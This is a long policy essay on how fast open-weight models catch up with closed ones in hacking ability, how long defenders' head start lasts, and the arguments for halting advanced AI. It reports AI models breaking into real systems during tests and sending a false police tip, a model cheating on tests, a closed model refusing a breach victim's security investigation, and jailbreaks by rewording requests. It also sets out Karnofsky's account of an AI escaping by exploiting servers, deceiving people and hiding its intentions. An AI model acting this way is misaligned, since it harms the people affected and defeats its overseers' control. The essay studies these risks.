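A lead in ability doesn't always help defenders. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a poison that a weaker model designed. The lead also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending on that task brings almost no advantage. In other respects, the simple model that Pilz and colleagues use understates the leaders' advantage, because leading companies have kept increasing their budgets and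 keep some of their discoveries secret.

Models also get cheaper to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, one of Lee's $1,000 browser attacks would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. Hacking may not get cheaper as fast as answering test questions does, but even a much slower fall in price would bring such attacks within the means of petty criminals.

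Followers can save further time by training on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. They pay only for the answers, not for the leader's long process of trial and error. Anthropic briefly had a policy of secretly weakening Fable 5's answers to suspected imitators to counter this. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a public release helps competitors catch up even when the weights stay private.

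Theft would be faster still, and defenders might not know that their time had run out.

### Measurements of the release lag

Researchers estimate the buffer by measuring the release lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The most detailed public measurement for computer security is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

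Part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. They covered all four of AISI's levels of experience, but only eight were expert tasks. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier.

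The other part was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders in security even when new.

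AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months from these results. It had previously estimated six to ten months, based on its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who waits a few months may therefore be able to afford many more attempts.

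The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real companies should be harder to attack. But AISI did little to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The difference matters for forecasting because better software for managing long tasks might fix a planning problem without a new model.

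The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines many tests into one estimate of ability, using a statistical method that accounts for task difficulty. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on computer security and a six-month-old one overall.

The gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models depends heavily on the test. In school mathematics competitions, they all scored between 95 and 100 per cent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 80. On a public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, they scored 21 and 57. Easy tests, such as the mathematics competitions, and developers' own claims can make trailing models look as if they have caught up. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at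 programming, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. Kimi K3 was much less reliable, but an attacker who can try ten times may need only one success.

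The newest result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the lag between open and closed models had broadly held steady while the level of skill available to everyone had risen.

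| Source and test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, computer security | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, security index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
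| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Researchers disagree partly because they measure the lag to different end dates. Raschka counts from the day a closed model first reached a score to the day an open-weight model with that score became available. For Kimi K3.1 Pro this was 64 days. By 3 December the same score was 93 days old, only because another 29 days had passed.

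Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months is the age of the matching closed models in October, some weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released. In the scores behind that figure, GLM-5.3 had 160, GPT-5.4 from March had 157, and GPT-5.5 from April had 162 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Raschka's method would count from April to about the end of August, giving four to five months, which agrees well with AISI's figure. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may mean little.

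The lag also depends on which capability is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind on a general index but matched a five-month-old model at attacking networks. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index from January 2026 onwards. The lag varies between open-weight developers too. Amazon's Ergo model was 175 days behind on Raschka's index when it was published on 1 December, nearly three times as far behind as Kimi. The length of a buffer depends on the fastest of these developers, so an average over all of them would overstate it.

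Companies have private models they haven't released, so their real lead is longer than the release lag. Defenders benefit from the extra months only if the company lets them use the model or warns them about what it can do.

Some attackers can misuse the closed model itself, so there is no buffer against them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker with little apparent skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine violations of its rules and GPT-5.2 flagged one. He then reworded the requests, and the models complied. The release lag is a good estimate of the buffer only if the closed model's safeguards work.

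### What a lag of four to seven months is worth

A lag in months also corresponds to a difference in ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leader that is L months ahead can complete tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long, which is about 1.8 times as long for a lag of four months and 2.8 times for seven.

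METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time gives factors of about 2.2 and 3.8. METR measured mostly software work rather than hacking, so these figures are less certain. Smooth trends also don't show sudden jumps, such as the one AISI saw in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open-weight model four months behind might be only slightly weaker than the leader just before such a jump and much weaker just after it.

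On these figures, if an attacker's open-weight model can manage a ten-hour attack, a defender with the best closed model can look for weaknesses that would take 18 to 38 hours to exploit. This advantage is useful for finding flaws but doesn't speed up installing the fixes. When faster progress widens the defender's advantage in ability, the hospital still has the same four to seven months to update its scanners.

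Four to seven months is long enough to update browsers and phones, and probably most cloud services, but too short to replace the control systems of a power station. We can't infer much about biology from this figure, since AISI tested only computer security and warns against applying its results to other abilities. Even a longer lag might be too short to build vaccine factories.

### Ways to create or lengthen the buffer

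Under *staged release*, a developer gives access to a few users first and to more people later. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing a small version in February and the full one in November. *Tiered release* gives different groups different versions at the same time, as Anthropic does with Fable for the public and Mythos for approved organisations. A developer can combine the two by moving a model from the restricted tier to the public one once defenders have had time to use it.

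Anthropic deliberately gave trusted defenders a head start in April 2026 by offering Mythos Preview only to them, through Project Glasswing. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had reached everyone else. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, and Epoch AI's index still put GLM-5.3 slightly behind Mythos Preview, 160 to 165. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in early November, matched even the later Mythos 5. The head start therefore lasted about five months if one counts GLM-5.3, or about seven if one counts only Kimi K3.1 Pro.

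Restricted tiers depend on checking who users are, because a request seldom shows whether its sender means harm. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. Registration discourages casual misuse and leaves a record for investigators, although a criminal could still steal an approved user's account.

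Developers of open-weight models can delay releasing the weights, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3 while vetted partners tested it. Two weeks is enough to find some flaws, but rarely enough to fix them and update the affected systems. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

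Governments can use export controls to impose a delay on developers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models, but it exempted weights that a developer had published. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The June 2026 order against Anthropic went further by covering use of a model over the internet. But four days after the order, while Fable 5 was still offline, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. The United States could restrict foreign access to an American model, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

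Restricting chips may work better than restricting weights. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Toner thinks chip controls could limit how many developers can train leading models, although they cannot stop someone from running a finished model on eight chips in a basement. If so, the controls lengthen the buffer by slowing the developers most likely to match the leaders and publish the result. Just Security says export controls "may buy time" but are unlikely to succeed when open-weight releases and the people who adapt them are spread around the world.

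On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing general releases of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. He said the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

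That estimate covers only the training delay. The pause on releases could do more for defenders, because while a model is unreleased, the public can't trick it and competitors can't train on its answers. But the pause gives defenders a head start only if they get the model, or at least its findings, while everyone else waits. Anthropic will also resume releases when its own filters are good enough, which is the wrong condition for this purpose. Better filters make Claude safer but offer no protection against an equally capable open-weight model from another company.

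The pause will also make the release lag harder to interpret. If Fable 5.2 stays the strongest public model for several months, an open-weight model may match it and appear to have caught up with the leaders, even though Anthropic's private models are still well ahead.

### Whether defenders can use the time

Uren thinks the effort to limit access is a distraction. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk. He wrote this in June, and by November anyone could download such a model, though not everyone can run it. CAISI used data-centre chips to run even the older GLM-5.2.

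His forecast has held up well, but delay is still useful. As he says, governments and companies need a long time to strengthen their computer systems, and each month without a widely available attack tool gives them more time. His argument is strongest against governments that focus on restrictions and neglect the repairs.

The time gained by restricting access is most likely to be wasted at the repair stage, because a developer can't make a hospital install an update. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a surge of newly disclosed flaws in October and emergency teams under strain. He takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now repairing things. That is plausible, but the number of flaws found or people at work does not show how many important systems will still lack the fix when attackers get the ability, which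 matters more. A restriction would be easier to justify if it came with a deadline for repairs and money for organisations that cannot afford them.

Restricted access also favours the organisations that receive it. A large bank with early access to a model can repair its software while a smaller competitor remains exposed, and the bank may also learn to use the model for other work. The company or official that chooses the recipients has an incentive to include friends and good customers.

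Some defenders can benefit without being on a list. Axios reports that Z.ai offers to use one of its models to scan the public code of volunteer-run software projects for flaws. A developer of closed models could do the same and send the maintainers its findings without letting them use the model. This works less well for private systems, whose owners may not want to show their code to an AI company.

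The buffer may also end earlier than expected. In July AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only about two months after GLM-5.2, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it used the same base model. The company attributed all of the improvement to further training. Other people can also train a published model further, so a model that looked safe at release may not stay that way. Defenders who plan around an average lag of five months would be unprepared if the lag were only two months.

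Defenders may sometimes have no buffer. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers can miss a dangerous ability in testing, so it is discovered only after the model is widely available. Attackers could then find it at the same time as defenders, or earlier.

Toner acknowledges that her approach may not always work. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She is much less confident that a buffer would help with a system that its developer cannot control.

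## The case that neither wide access nor tight control is safe

People who doubt that even the developers can control these systems tend to think we should decide whether to build them before we debate who gets access. They would rather such systems did not exist yet, even if only one company had them.

### Aguirre's gates

The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out a full version of this view in *Keep the Future Human*. He splits the idea of "human-level AI" into autonomy (the ability to act without supervision), generality (breadth), and intelligence (competence at mental tasks).

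A system with only one of intelligence, generality and autonomy is a tool. AlphaGo plays one game superbly, and a bidding program acts on its own, but only at auctions. Systems with two are more useful and riskier. Aguirre sees the real danger in systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best people, because only they could replace people wholesale.

He doubts that anyone could control such a system. Developers train models by rewarding good answers, which teaches a model what people want without making it care. He compares the result to a psychopath who knows the rules and follows them while it suits him. Almost any goal also gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Perfect obedience wouldn't solve the problem either, because if one country controlled such a system, every rival would have a reason to attack.

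Aguirre therefore wants governments to close the "gates" to this region with four measures:

- Developers would report the computing power they use to train and run models, and inspectors would verify the figures.
- Laws and security features inside the chips would cap both amounts. The cap on training limits how capable a system can become, and the cap on running limits its speed and the number of copies.
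- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if nobody could prove negligence.
- The most capable systems would need safety guarantees before anyone built them. By a guarantee he means a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers supply in other safety-critical fields.

Computing power is only a rough stand-in for the three properties. Because equally capable models need less and less computing power to train and run, a fixed cap would let through more dangerous systems over time, and regulators would have to keep lowering it.

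It is also hard to say on which side of the gates the best models of 2026 fall, because Aguirre would permit general systems at human level but not above it, and the abilities of a model like Claude Fable 5.2 are uneven. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he asks whether people can manage the powerful tools he would allow, and answers "a clear...maybe". He also wants strong restrictions on publishing those tools, because users can remove the safeguards. His position on systems below the gates is therefore closest to that of the supporters of tight control.

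### Why obedient AI might not be enough

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it reliably does what people intend. If they learned to align every system, most of the worry about losing control would disappear. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen says he thinks a large danger would remain, because it comes from the power these systems provide, regardless of who uses it.

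He argues that deep knowledge of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and physicists could hardly have made the benefits possible without the weapons. An AI that speeds up science will therefore speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies. Its developer can train it to refuse certain requests, but armies and other groups will want versions that don't refuse. Those versions are easier to build because "understand the world" is a clearer target than any agreed list of forbidden subjects. One responsible laboratory doesn't change this unless it also stops everyone else from building them.

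Nielsen also says alignment research has made matters worse. Training models on human ratings of their answers made ChatGPT polite enough to be a successful product, and that success helped start the race between companies. He concludes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

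*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares aligning an AI to making matches safe. Societies control fire by changing the match's surroundings, through building codes, materials, alarms and fire brigades. These protections, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year in 2014, develop only as fast as institutions can put them in place.

His argument is about superintelligence, so it applies only in a weaker form to systems slightly above human level. Such systems would make discoveries more like a large group of good scientists than like a new kind of mind. They could also speed up defences, especially in software, where repairs don't require rebuilding anything. The claim about alignment research is hard to test, because companies might have found another way to make chatbots presentable.

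Nielsen doesn't ask for a halt. On what to do instead, he says "I wish I knew", but he leans towards building up defences and institutions outside the AI companies, much as Buterin does. He does describe one halt that scientists chose themselves. Biologists in a small field with no customers waiting had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, until many of them concluded that natural immune systems might not recognise such bacteria and publicly gave up the work.

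### How a slightly superhuman system could escape

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, argued in 2022 that the threat AI poses to civilisation depends more on the number of copies than on the ability of a single system, which might be only a little better than a good hacker. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, assumes a system that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and no more.

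Karnofsky supposes that training such a system needs 10^30 calculations and that running one copy needs 10^14 per second. The computers that did the training could then supply

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of work, or about 300 million years. The developer could run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, before buying a single extra chip.

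A newer estimate starts from how much people use AI. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a human worker thinks the equivalent of 240,000 tokens a day, that output equals about 80 million workers. Based instead on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of METR's software tasks, it equals between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. These figures apply only to tasks the models can already do, which is a much weaker assumption than Karnofsky's.

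Copies can also run fast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That is as much thinking as 50 million people do, although some work has to happen in sequence and some has to wait for the physical world.

In Karnofsky's account, an AI could escape without superhuman ability. One copy finds a flaw in the company's servers, the kind competent people find all the time, and copies itself elsewhere. It earns money online and gets people to rent more computers for it by paying or deceiving them. The remaining copies go on working normally, so the company notices nothing wrong.

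Rare failures also become likely over a large number of tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs a million tasks a day and that one in ten million ends with a copy of the AI escaping unnoticed. Over 30 days, the expected number of escapes is 3, and the chance of at least one is about 95 per cent.

An escape would still be many steps from a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree that people can lose control of systems that don't surpass them in every field, but argue that each later step, including the failure of every attempt to intervene or recover, needs its own evidence. People would also have millions of copies that they could use to watch for escaped ones. This is Altman's 2015 argument that many AIs would restrain a bad one. Karnofsky replied that it fails if most of the AIs can cooperate and have goals that conflict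 with ours. He has since become somewhat more hopeful. He guessed that AIs at different companies might struggle to coordinate in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025.

### Whether wide access makes an escape likelier

There are good reasons to think wide access makes losing control of an AI more likely. If thousands of organisations run their own copies of an open-weight model, the most careless of them is the most likely to cause an accident, and nobody can recall the model afterwards. Some owners will also remove the limits on purpose. In 2023 an anonymous user gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity, apparently for fun, and it managed little beyond web searches and some tweets. A much more capable model given the same goal could do serious harm. An open-weight model could also act unsupervised without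 escaping, because its weights are already widely available and an operator may not be watching it.

Scott Alexander, who attacked OpenAI's founding idea in 2015, now thinks wide access matters less than this suggests. In his 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he describes himself as neutral about open-weight models. In 2015 he had imagined AI as a clever algorithm that might leak and turn anybody into a leading laboratory. It turned out to depend on enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but, he says, not improve on it. (They can improve it somewhat, since further training is cheap.)

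His main argument is that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, so they should reach any dangerous level first. If they are aligned, they can use those months to warn people and help them prepare, and defenders will still have the stronger systems afterwards.

This argument depends on the closed models being aligned, and Alexander says in the same essay that nobody currently knows how to align AI. If the leading closed model has goals of its own, it will pose a danger six months before any open-weight model does, and keeping its weights secret won't prevent that. Open-weight models would then add fairly little to the risk of a takeover, as Alexander concludes, but for the much less comforting reason that a closed model would already pose that risk.

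A third possibility is that closed models are imperfectly aligned and people find out because the models visibly misbehave. Relying on this warning might work well for clumsy systems, but it works badly for capable ones. As Karnofsky said in the same interview, the best strategy for an AI that sought power would be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything.

Alexander thinks people must prepare for an AI takeover in advance because a superintelligence would hide its intentions. He would not do the same for crime, because he expects criminals to cause visible damage early on and governments to respond, perhaps by banning open weights. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would use up goodwill and fail. But he concedes that bioterrorism is so rare that AI might go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold without any attack in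 between. Another weakness of his plan is that a ban after the first disaster would leave already published models on people's computers.

### Misbehaviour in tightly held systems

Events in 2026 gave some support to the idea that faults would appear first in developers' own systems. In July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that several models, including an internal research model, had broken into real systems during security tests before release. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

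Anthropic responded with a filter that blocks attempts to break out of a test and alerts a person. It also searched records of recent internal tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company reported no case in which a model had broken through its containment software to reach forbidden outside systems, though models had exploited mistakes in how staff had set it up.

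Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises a further report, published by Anthropic on 9 October, on unintended actions, some of them on real websites. Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to get data that the owners charge for. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

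Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the false tip came from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions banned several kinds of action but did not mention filling in forms, so the incident looks more like the result of careless instructions than an attempt by the model to escape control.

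Police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, and this delay is more worrying than the tip itself. It would use up a third of Alexander's six months. But Anthropic could cut off all its tests from the internet with one decision. Nobody could do that for a model running on thousands of strangers' computers, so these incidents weaken the claim that tight control is safe but don't make wide access look any safer.

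### A separate agent for each user

Well-behaved models can also produce bad results together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups of users who share something scarce, using 77 scenarios in four settings: an overnight computing budget, a queue of code changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. It tested up to five models per setting and usually ran each scenario 20 times. In one arrangement, a single agent served all the users. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another.

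The table gives scores for two Claude models. The first two rows are percentages of the best possible result, and the third is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
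| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The separate agents nearly always passed the request on, but the agent placing the order had often done so before the message arrived.

Some agents also harmed other users. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

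This problem comes from having many users, and it arises whether or not the weights are public, since customers of a closed model also have separate agents. It seems fixable, because with better instructions the separate Opus 5 agents in the clinic scored 95 per cent and overtook the single agent. But somebody has to write the instructions or appoint a leader, and nobody has that job on the open internet.

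When Paliskara and colleagues raised the number of agents sharing the budget from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Karnofsky's three hundred million copies might therefore be much less formidable than three hundred million people, though it would be rash to rely on this, because the agents in the study had different users and no common goal. A large number of OpenAI's agents did work together on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

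### Objections to a halt

A halt works only if rivals can check that everyone has stopped. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre lists four ways a race can end: (1) the racers agree to stop or an outside force stops them, (2) one wins and stops the rest, (3) they destroy one another's ability to continue, or (4) several reach superintelligence together. He expects the last three to lead to war or loss of control. That is a strong reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't make one easier to get, and he grants that no racer can stop alone while the others keep going.

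Verification is most promising for large training runs, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips they need. Research on more efficient methods and further training of a published model would be much harder to detect. A halt would also leave today's open-weight models in circulation. And an authority able to inspect every data centre and disable chips would hold the kind of power that supporters of wide access fear.

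In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky doubts that most developers want to stop, and he rejects the idea that they would all slow down if the others did. He says many don't believe in the risks and would welcome a competitor's departure. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries left the field, progress would slow only slightly. He worked at Anthropic when he said this and his wife co-founded it, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His is also an argument only against stopping alone. He thinks that getting the risk really low would require rules that bind every developer.

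The other objection is that a halt would delay or forgo benefits. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks specialised tools would deliver most of the benefits and that people can build the rest later, once it is safe. That would be too late for people who die in the meantime. A halt might also mean losing AI's help with safety. Karnofsky hopes that a few months with systems of about human level could yield millions of person-years of work on alignment and defence. The 7 million workers in Epoch AI's estimate would produce nearly 2 million person-years in three months. That many copies could be dangerous or useful, depending on whether people can check their work.

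### What the four groups disagree about

Much of the dispute comes down to four questions of fact.

| Question | Answers, and the position each supports |
|---|---|
| How much do novices gain? | A great deal: tight control. Little beyond what existing tools give them: wide access. |
| Who gains more once attackers and defenders both have the system? | Attackers, permanently: tight control. Attackers, until defenders finish their repairs: a temporary restriction. Defenders: wide access. |
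| How long does control last? | Years: tight control. Months: a temporary restriction. Not even the developer has it: a halt. |
| Can tests detect a danger before release? | Yes: restrict the dangerous models and release the others. No: a halt, or at least much longer delays. |

The first two questions are about people, and researchers can study them by watching novices, attackers and defenders use real models. The third is partly about the AI systems. The fourth is the hardest to answer, because a capable model might behave well only while somebody is testing it.

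## What happened in computer security when such abilities spread in 2026

Events in 2026 came close to testing the first three of those questions. In April, Anthropic announced a model that could break into well-defended software by itself and shared it only with selected defenders. By the end of August, anyone could download a model nearly as good.

### The warning in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Fasano and colleagues at the company call it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to do something that software's owner never allowed, such as reading private files. Many people can find flaws, but turning one into a working exploit used to depend on a small number of specialists.

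In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could use a published security fix to work out how to attack a machine that had not installed it. The model succeeded with 8 of 18 fixes for the Firefox browser and 8 of 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Anthropic's cheaper public models could also build exploits when the company switched off their safeguards, but they built fewer.

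When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders their head start, it warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Three weeks later, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) forecast that attackers would probably exploit known but unfixed flaws more often over the following months, which would raise the risk of large disruptions.

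Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, though that figure counts discoveries and not repairs.

### The summer and the Hugging Face break-in

Concern about open-weight models began before any of them matched Mythos Preview. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled leading public models at operating a computer on its own and cost roughly half as much to run. CAISI's tests later placed it further behind than Axios had suggested.

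Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that GLM-5.2 was already good enough to be useful to criminals. In his view, no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a model can help without being excellent at writing exploits. He expects criminals to manage teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them with only occasional supervision. If a gang runs the model on its own computers, no AI company can monitor its requests. If Saxe is right, tests of exploit-building understate how much a mediocre model helps criminals.

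The most serious known break-in of the summer, the breach of Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's own models. When Hugging Face sought AI help with its investigation, the leading American models refused because of their safeguards, according to Axios, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

The attack came from a tightly held system, and the safeguards on closed models hindered the victim. Both facts support wide access. But this was one incident, and Hugging Face employs experts who can set up a large model in an emergency, which most victims could not have done. A closed developer could also solve the problem by approving security teams in advance, so that its models would not refuse them during an attack.

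In August the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Open-source agents can run on closed models, so the attackers may not have used an open-weight model.

### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find flaws through practice in controlled environments. The company released the weights on 28 August, after a two-week delay. That was 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, within the lag of four to seven months that AISI had estimated in July.

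Z.ai presented the release as an answer to Glasswing. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that volunteer developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best.

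GLM-5.3 was closer to Anthropic's models on some tasks than on others. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8 per cent. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for real flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent.

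The gap between GLM-5.3 and the original Mythos Preview in building exploits was small. CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57 per cent on a public test of exploit-building. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic's own comparison also put the two models close together. That comparison alone would not be conclusive, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down a competitor and a political reason to play up the danger.

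Open-weight models improved very fast. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model a few weeks earlier, had scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench in testing by NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 separately and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

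*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded in attacks with several stages, but in separate tests it broke its instructions. A model that gets the right answer by cheating may be less skilled than its score suggests, although the cheating would probably not matter to a criminal.

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past these safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. None of these methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

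GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill 320 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Most users therefore rent access from a company that runs the model and could in principle watch for misuse.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

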